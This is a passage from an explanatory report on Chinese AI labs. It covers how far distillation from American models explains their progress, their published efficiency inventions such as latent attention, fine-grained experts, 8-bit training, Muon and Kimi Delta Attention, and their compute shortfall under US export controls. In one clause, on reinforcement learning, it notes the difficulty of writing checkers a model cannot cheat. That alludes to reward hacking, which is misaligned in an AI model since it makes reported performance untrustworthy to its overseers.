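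Buying a teacher model's outputs costs much less than building the teacher. At GPT-5.2's January 2026 price of $4.81 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost about $480,000. The agencies object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data it obtained by distillation. That is a fair criticism of how people have used the figure, but adding the price of the data would not change it much. The figure also leaves out a larger cost, the research that went into the American models, which the follower does not pay for.

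### What the student keeps

DeepSeek's smaller models, built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, show how much a student model can learn from a modest amount of text. Epoch AI lists the scores by the number of parameters each model uses per token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
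| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, even the 7-billion-parameter student stayed within five points of its teacher, R1. On GPQA, the largest student was nine points behind, and the smallest scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Science questions depend more on stored facts, and small models have less room for them. R1 can also store facts in many more parameters than the 37 billion it uses for each token.

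How much distillation reduces compute depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI finds that it cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by factors of a hundred or more on MATH, but only by a factor of several on GPQA.

A lab that wants a good general model needs gains across many skills, so Epoch AI also looked at broader cases. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the tokens. Voters chose GPT-5 over GPT-5-mini, which is probably several times smaller, only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy and guesses that distillation cuts the compute that a compute-poor lab needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

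If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, a lab with a tenth of a leader's compute could do what would otherwise take three-tenths. That is a large benefit, but the leader would still have more than three times as much effective compute. The real benefit may be smaller, because the leaders distil their own models too. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use, which would make a follower look closer to its teacher than it is.

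### Main cause or one factor among several?

A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic makes a somewhat weaker claim, that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

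The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is concerned about the effect of distillation over several generations of models (CNAS, 2026). It argues that Chinese labs keep the gains each time they distil a new American model, just as AI may begin to speed up its own development. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped in its own training. Distillation could matter in this way even if its direct effect on any single model were moderate.

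The main counterargument is that another model's answers cannot replace the attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning, because they show what the other model would do from its own starting point. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled text mostly gives a model a good start, and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. Another model's answers help little with the difficult parts of that stage, which are building varied environments, writing checkers that a model cannot cheat, and running the training efficiently.

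R1-Zero is the best evidence for this view. Its score in contest mathematics rose about fivefold during reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's own problems, with no examples of reasoning from another model. Its base model had learned from web pages that probably included some text written by ChatGPT, but a few stray answers among trillions of tokens can't explain that rise.

Distilled text is also a limited shortcut. Interconnects describes many cases where outputs from a particular teacher model unexpectedly made the student worse. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers building open models have had trouble updating their recipes to use the newest teachers. Lambert says a lab with a first set of distilled examples still has a great deal of work to do before its model performs like Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

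Chinese labs have other sources of training examples. American labs buy worked solutions from scientists, doctors and programmers through companies such as Scale and Mercor, and Millidge sees no reason why Chinese labs couldn't do the same at home, but outputs from a teacher model are faster to get and much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* adds that independent labs depend on these outputs more than the large technology companies do. The large companies have data of their own, such as Xiaomi's from its devices and ByteDance's video.

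Differences between the companies also suggest that distillation is not the main cause. In Anthropic's figures, MiniMax made almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but its models are not generally considered correspondingly better. ByteDance and Tencent also have strong models, and neither is among the six companies in the advisory. This evidence is not conclusive, because the agencies may have missed some activity and the companies differ in many other ways.

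The agencies may be right that distillation is central to how these companies work, because developers everywhere use synthetic data daily. But their published evidence covers how often the companies queried American models, which does not show how much the companies' own models improved as a result. To measure that, a lab would have to train the same model with and without the American answers, and no Chinese lab has published such a comparison. On the present evidence, distillation is one important factor among several. It probably helps most when a lab enters a field where it has little training data of its own. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

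Lambert also expects the benefit to shrink as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. Some labs now use a newer method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and one or more teachers correct it token by token. This again requires the teacher's internal probabilities, which American labs do not disclose for their closed models. Chinese labs using the method will therefore have to learn mainly from their own models or from open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese.

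## What have Chinese labs invented themselves?

Chinese labs have done most of their original work on how to design models and run them cheaply, which a lab cannot learn by training on another model's answers. They have published much of this work, so outsiders can see what each idea does, what it saves and whose earlier work it extends.

### Latent attention

When a transformer produces a new token, it draws on the earlier ones through a step called attention. In every layer, the software computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token. It compares the query with every earlier key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

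output = Σ weight(*j*) × value(*j*), with weight(*j*) proportional to exp(query · key(*j*))

Each layer runs many of these operations, called "heads", in parallel. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, and in a long conversation it can limit how many users a chip can serve.

Engineers had already shrunk the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values, though this reduced quality somewhat, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek introduced a different method, multi-head latent attention, in its V2 model of 2024. One matrix compresses each token's information into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and other matrices expand it into keys and values for all the heads when needed. Training sets these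 matrices along with the rest of the model, so the compression learns to keep the useful information.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the settings needed to calculate how much memory latent attention saves. V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 heads, and each head's key and value contain 128 numbers each. Ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer for each token. Latent attention stores 512, plus 64 that carry the token's position. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the longest V3 accepts, would need about 512 GB of memory with ordinary attention and 9 GB with latent attention.

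| Method | Numbers per layer, per token | Memory per token | Memory for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 512 GB |
| Heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values | 2,048 | 250 KB | 32 GB |
| Latent attention | 576 | 70 KB | 9 GB |

The Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used have 80 GB of memory each, so one conversation under ordinary attention would fill more than six of them. Latent attention needs 57 times less memory than ordinary attention, but only about 3.6 times less than shared keys and values, which developers of large models commonly used by 2024.

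*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 70 KB per token for V3, and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama has about twice as many layers as V3, so the method accounts for only part of the gap.

*Kimi K3* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that latent attention saves work while a model writes but adds work while it processes a prompt. It therefore suits reasoning models, which write at length, better than coding agents, which repeatedly read long files. Most developers of leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek, have since returned to designs in which attention heads share keys and values.

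### More and smaller experts

Much of a transformer's computation happens in layers that process each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, such a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have a huge number of parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. The idea dates from 1991, and Google's GShard system had already applied it to large transformers.

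In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) made two changes to the mixture-of-experts design. First, they split the experts into smaller ones. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router can pick 8 of 64 for the same amount of computation, which gives more than 4.4 billion combinations, so each expert can specialise more. Second, they set aside some experts to process every token, so that the others need not all learn the same common knowledge. They credit an earlier version of the second idea to Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022).

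DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeekMoE, performed about as well as the company's conventional 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the computation. Both were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. An early trial at 145 billion parameters matched a conventional 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the computation. DeepSeek-V3 uses one shared expert, or subnetwork, and 8 of 256 others for each token. Zhao and colleagues put its training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed.

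A common problem in mixture-of-experts models is that the router can send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn almost nothing. Developers usually add a penalty for this during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek instead lowered an expert's score slightly after each step in which it received too many tokens, and raised it slightly after each step in which it received too few.

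### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers normally train models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory and in theory double the speed of the main calculations, but they cover a narrow range. Software has to scale a table of values to fit that range, so one very large value can push the small ones towards zero.

DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 loses precision when adding up 8-bit products, with an error of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

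Other researchers had already worked on 8-bit training, but DeepSeek says it was the first to show that the method works for an extremely large model. DeepSeek's grouping is close to the "microscaling" number formats that other researchers proposed in 2023, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips support.

### Sparse and compressed attention

Latent attention makes each stored entry smaller, but the software still compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In 2025 DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which it used in V3.2. A small component that takes little compute scores the earlier tokens, and the full calculation covers only those with the highest scores. A version that Moonshot now uses selects at most 2,048 tokens, which is 0.2% of a million-token conversation.

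DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on preview versions of two models. The models alternate between two kinds of attention layer. One merges every few consecutive tokens into a single entry and selects the most relevant entries. The other merges much longer stretches and uses all the entries. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most for predicting the next one.

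DeepSeek estimates that, for a million-token text, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, although it uses more parameters per token. Most of the reduction comes from compression, and some comes from storing most of the cache as 8-bit numbers, which alone nearly halves its size.

V4 also changes how information travels between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. An earlier method, hyper-connections, splits the total into several streams and mixes them between layers, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many layers. Its remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, allows only mixing matrices that have no negative numbers and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Such a matrix cannot make the signal larger. Without this limit, a signal that grew 5% per layer would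 be almost 19 times as large after 60 layers.

### Muon at large scale

An optimiser is the rule that turns training errors into changes to the weights. The usual one, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a whole matrix of weights together. A typical update is large in a few directions and small in the rest. If the sizes were 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon would bring all three close to 1, so the model also learns along the directions where the update was small.

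Jordan's results came from small models. Moonshot's researchers found that Muon's advantage faded in longer runs because some weights grew too large (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*). They shrank the weights slightly at every step and adjusted the size of the updates to the shape of each matrix. With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute for comparable results.

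Outside estimates of the gain vary. *Muon* (2025) also found that Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute, while *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed only 10–15% fewer tokens to reach the same training error. Even the smaller saving is worthwhile on a run that costs millions of dollars.

Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. It had to add a safeguard against instability in the attention layers, and reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that training ran through 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the error. DeepSeek achieved a similar result with AdamW, completing V3's training without restarting from an earlier point.

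### Kimi Delta Attention

Moonshot's other large contribution replaces most of the key-value cache. It starts from linear attention, an older method that drops the step of turning comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The arithmetic can then run in a different order, and the software needs no list of past keys and values. It keeps a single matrix *S* of fixed size and updates it with each token:

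*S* (new) = *S* (old) + value × key

(the product of value and key here is itself a matrix). To retrieve information, the software multiplies *S* by a query. The cost of a new token no longer depends on how long the text is, but entries pile up in *S* and blur together. A later method, DeltaNet, corrects what is already there:

*S* (new) = *S* (old) − β × (*S* (old) × key − value) × key

DeltaNet first retrieves what the matrix *S* holds for this key, then writes only a correction towards the new value, with β setting the correction's strength. Suppose a document puts a meeting on Tuesday and later moves it to Friday. Plain linear attention would mix the two days, while DeltaNet can mostly replace Tuesday with Friday. Gated DeltaNet added a rate at which old information fades, and Kimi Delta Attention gives each row of the matrix its own rate.

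*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 48-billion-parameter model with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of latent attention. On every task tested, this model beat one trained in the same way that used only latent attention. At a context of a million tokens, it generated text up to six times as fast. It also cut the cache by up to 75%, because only one layer in four still has a cache that grows with the text.

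The saving is smaller in a real service. Providers store the results of processing a prompt's opening section for reuse when the same text comes back, but a single matrix cannot be returned to an earlier state. According to SemiAnalysis, the serving software vLLM therefore saves copies of the matrix every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt.

### What Kimi K3 added

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a production version of Kimi Linear, scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. Apart from Kimi Delta Attention, its main new feature since K2 is attention residuals, which Moonshot developed to address the same problem as DeepSeek's hyper-connections. They let a layer draw on the separate outputs of earlier groups of layers, rather than only the running total, with learned weights that favour the useful ones.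 SemiAnalysis estimates that they make compute 1.25 times as efficient. Raschka says they add about 4% more computation in training and 2% more in use.

K3 also has 896 experts and uses 16 of them per token. It compresses the data before they reach the experts, which Raschka considers essentially the same technique that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses.

On its Kimi site, Moonshot estimates that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did. The estimate includes gains from better data and training methods as well as the new design, and Moonshot does not say how much each contributed. It used the gain to build a bigger model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3, priced at $15 per million output tokens, with R1, which was a cheap substitute for American models.

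### Who took the ideas up

Other Chinese labs adopted many of these ideas quickly, and K3 and its successor borrow from DeepSeek.

| Idea | Earlier work it extends | Users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention (DeepSeek, 2024) | Heads that share keys and values | Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 |
| Sparse attention (DeepSeek, 2025) | Attention limited to recent tokens | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
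| Muon at large scale (Moonshot, 2025) | Jordan's Muon | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Kimi Delta Attention (Moonshot, 2025) | Linear attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, AliceAI-Foundation |
| Constrained hyper-connections (DeepSeek, 2026) | Hyper-connections | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash |

Raschka and SemiAnalysis are the sources for the Zhipu and Moonshot models.

Moonshot's comparisons could favour its own method, Kimi Delta Attention, so outside tests matter. The best one is in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which compares the method with Gated DeltaNet on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Models using Kimi Delta Attention scored about 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics and 5 points higher on a broad knowledge test, and the developers adopted the method.

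There is less evidence that American labs have adopted these ideas. The American lab Arcee cites Kimi K2 and Kimi Linear in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), but a citation shows only that its researchers knew the work. Nvidia's compression of the data going to its experts resembles latent attention, but that doesn't prove Nvidia took the idea from DeepSeek. Meta's Muse Glimmer still uses shared keys and values, according to Raschka. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether they use any of these ideas or had some of them first.

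### Cheaper methods or new approaches?

Most of the items on the list refine methods that others had already published, so that roughly the same model needs less memory or compute. These include latent attention, small experts, 8-bit training, sparse attention and Muon. Raschka similarly describes most of K3 as existing components replaced by more efficient versions.

His one exception is attention residuals, which add a little computation and change the information each layer receives. But they refine a part that every transformer already has, and nobody has yet shown that they let a model do a new kind of task.

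Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, is a better counterexample. Full attention, in which each token attends to every earlier one, has defined the transformer since 2017. Linear attention had usually done worse on tasks that depended on recalling something much earlier in the text. Zhang and colleagues write that theirs is the first linear design to beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. Moonshot then built K3, a model close to the frontier that uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 attention layers. If labs eventually drop full attention altogether, K3 will look like the start of that change.

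Even so, the central idea came from DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, which were developed elsewhere. Songlin Yang, who wrote a standard explanation of DeltaNet, co-wrote *Kimi Linear*. K3 also keeps full attention in the remaining quarter of those layers, and its most striking gains are in speed and memory. Moonshot's achievement was making a promising research idea work at full scale, much as it did with Muon.

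Large enough savings can also make new things practical. With ordinary attention and V3's settings, a million-token conversation would take about 4,000 GB of memory, far too much to offer to the public. DeepSeek argues that V4's savings make conversations of this length routine and so help with long tasks. Million-token contexts were new for DeepSeek, but Google had already offered them in 2024.

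It is fair to say that nearly all Chinese contributions are improvements in efficiency, but these improvements are not minor. A lab that halves the compute it needs can train a model twice as demanding on the same chips. Chinese labs have not introduced an idea like the reasoning model, which opened a direction that other labs then followed. R1 came close, but OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models were worth pursuing.

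### Did the shortage of chips cause the inventions?

A popular explanation for Chinese labs' inventions is that American export controls forced their engineers to be clever. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* repeats this view from technical commentary but does not test it.

The timing is consistent with chip controls having prompted this work, since they began in October 2022 and DeepSeek's paper on small experts, the earliest Chinese work described here, appeared in January 2024. But the underlying ideas are often older than the controls, and many came from people with no shortage of chips. Mixture of experts had been in use for years, and researchers proposed sharing keys and values between heads in 2019. Jordan published Muon after the controls began, but they did not apply to American researchers like him.

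Some of DeepSeek's engineering does look like a response to the export controls. Nvidia made the H800 for China as a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips. In training V3, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication, and it limited each token to experts on at most four machines. Both measures would have mattered less with faster links. The loss of precision in 8-bit sums is a different case, because it affects Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100s that American labs were buying.

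Money was a constraint as well as chips. Zhao and colleagues describe the cost of huge clusters as a barrier for smaller teams, and they list Alibaba and ByteDance alongside Google, xAI and Meta as owners of such clusters. They name DeepSeek and France's Mistral as start-ups trying to compete without one. On this account, DeepSeek's position had as much to do with its small size as with being Chinese.

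Companies with plenty of chips also want savings of this kind. Zhao and colleagues note that models' demand for memory has been growing by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. Nvidia, which makes its own chips, also compresses the data sent to the experts in its models.

The chip shortage probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers chose and how hard they worked on them, particularly in getting the most out of the H800. It does not explain well where their ideas came from. The popular story also omits a drawback of the shortage, which is that a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

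## How much computing power do Chinese labs have, and can policy supply more?

Even a lab that knows how a rival trained its model needs chips for experiments, training and serving users. According to Epoch AI, some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute as training runs grow, so a lab with more compute gains more from the same published idea than a follower with less.

### Bigger versions of the same design

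The cost of pre-training depends mainly on how many parameters a model uses for each token and how much text it reads. Researchers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The last column of the table applies this rule to three Chinese models.

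| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives K2's parameter counts and puts K2 and V3 on the same main line of design. K2 has about 55% more parameters than V3 but took about the same amount of computing power to train, because it uses slightly fewer of them per token. Training V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as training V3, mostly because DeepSeek more than doubled the amount of training text.

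*DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek kept the expert layers of its older V3 model with minor changes and did not change how it trains the model to predict several tokens ahead. DeepSeek dropped V3's limit on how many machines could hold the experts for one token, and reorganised the computation to keep training fast. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, 2.7 times as many as K2.

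A model of that size is expensive to serve. Even at four bits per parameter, K3's weights take up 1,400 GB, the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, and storing data about users' conversations takes more. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and stopped selling new consumer subscriptions three days later. It said that requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and brought its cluster close to capacity, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). It reserved its chips for existing subscribers and planned to reopen sales gradually as new capacity arrived, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026).

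The launch was harder on Moonshot because it had not yet published K3's weights. Nobody else could run the model until 27 July, so all the demand fell on Moonshot's own servers, as The Next Web's *Kimi K3 is so popular Moonshot ran out of GPUs* points out. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that open weights let a lab draw on computing power that other companies have paid for. This helps with serving users, but Moonshot still has to run experiments and train its next model on chips it owns or rents.

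### How large is the gap?

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The measure ignores memory and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are hard to use at full speed.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu did, and Epoch AI says OpenAI's lead over them was even wider.

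The best evidence on individual sites comes from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment, because the heat it can remove limits the power the computers can draw. They left out one zone where the roofs had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. They assumed that Huawei had filled each remaining building with chips it sold about four months before the building opened.

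The Horinger campus has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in all, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100e for the campus in early 2028.

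National totals are less certain. In November 2025 Sinolytics used Epoch AI's estimates to put the United States at about 70% of the world's AI compute and China at about 15%. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data-centre facilities and counted over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. By these figures America has 2.3 times China's data-centre capacity but nearly five times its AI compute. The comparison is rough, because ordinary computing accounts for much of both countries' capacity, but it suggests that China's shortage of good chips is worse than its shortage of data centres.

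### What Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors

The unconfirmed minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting in May 2026 give the frankest account of the shortage. According to Zhang, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. He said the company had achieved results comparable to those of the leading American labs with about a twentieth of their computing power. He attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to the difference in computing power.

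He also said that the largest current models use roughly 800 billion parameters per token, while China's best use tens of billions. By the rule of thumb, DeepSeek's 20,000 chips could pre-train V4-Pro in about two weeks if they were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Pre-training on the same text with 800 billion parameters per token would occupy all of the chips for about seven and a half months, leaving none for experiments or users.

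Other remarks attributed to Liang suggest that compute does not explain everything. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, published translated questions and answers from a circulating transcript of the meeting. In them, Liang says that exploratory research on open problems such as continual learning needs ideas and very few chips. He also says that Chinese labs lag in high-quality labelled data mainly because they started later, and that more money or chips would not help them catch up much faster. He expects the data problem to ease within a year.

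Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek also pays junior researchers about half what OpenAI and Anthropic do, even after allowing for lower prices in China. Compute is probably the largest disadvantage, since it affects so much of a lab's work, but Liang had a reason to stress it because he was speaking to people whose money would buy chips.

### American export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions of its chips for Chinese customers. According to MERICS, it sold more than a million of one of these, the H20, in 2024, while Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 and said it would normally refuse one. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia then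 reported a quarter with no H20 sales in China.

Washington later relaxed its controls on the stronger H200, but Chinese companies could still rent American chips in foreign data centres, and in November 2026 it moved against this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips.

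The rule applies to the chips, not directly to the rental. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. An operator that starts serving such customers after receiving the chips also needs a licence.

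"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s, under 4% of what DeepSeek reportedly has. The limit covers linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer across them.

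The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

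Nobody knows how much compute Chinese labs stand to lose. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers do not publish how much they rent out, and until this rule there was no cap on what a Chinese customer could rent, even of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot enforce even the existing controls until cloud providers identify their customers.

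### Stockpiles and smuggling

Chinese companies bought large quantities of wafers and memory before each control took effect. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million of advanced silicon wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a shell company in 2024. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, before the United States restricted it at the end of that year. HBM supplies data to the processor quickly, and an AI chip without it is idle much of the time. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026.

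Smuggling is harder to measure. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Commerce and Justice departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into firms suspected of diverting chips to China. Epoch AI uses unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Asian distributors to estimate how much memory is smuggled, and calls the result highly speculative.

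### Huawei's Ascend chips

The state's long-term plan is to make the chips in China. Its chip funds pay for much of the manufacturing, and Huawei designs the leading line, Ascend. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which is two generations old. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total compute output is about 4% of Nvidia's.

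Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its chips are weaker. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. Huawei's output depends on how much memory it can get from different sources.

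| Chip | Expected in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese-made HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for 80,000 |

Huawei designed the 950 around this shortage. The 950PR processes users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic, so slower memory does little harm. The 950DT generates the answers, which requires constant reading from memory, so it gets the scarce HBM.

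Three foreign companies supply essentially all of the world's HBM, according to Akimitsu, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is only starting to produce it in quantity. Processors are a bottleneck too. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, cannot buy the best lithography machines, and its leading process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

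Large chips are particularly difficult for SMIC because one defect can ruin a whole piece of silicon. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, then the working share at other sizes is roughly

0.7^(area ÷ 137)

This gives about 18% for a 665-square-millimetre piece and 35% for a 400-square-millimetre one. Epoch AI's 70% figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but the calculation shows why Huawei went from two pieces of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950.

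Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Any two chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed, but Huawei's chips share routes to distant parts of the system, and traffic can slow down on those routes. According to the minutes, Liang said the 950 system was comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and that production capacity was the main constraint.

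Epoch AI's figures support his view for some kinds of work but not all. At its assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. A lab that mainly uses its chips to generate long answers for users could reasonably consider them equally good value.

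### What it costs to buy Chinese

Beijing's limits on H200 imports and the provinces' power subsidies push companies towards Chinese chips. Hart (2026) says in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist.

Switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips can be difficult. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The weak point was CANN, Huawei's equivalent of the software used to program Nvidia's chips. MERICS described frequent random crashes in 2025, and models that ran on one generation of Ascend needed substantial changes to run on the next.

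Limiting imports also reduces the computing power available to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the arithmetic speed of an H100, so three million of them would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate. The council uses the estimate to argue against American sales, but it also shows how much computing power Beijing gives up when it turns such chips away.

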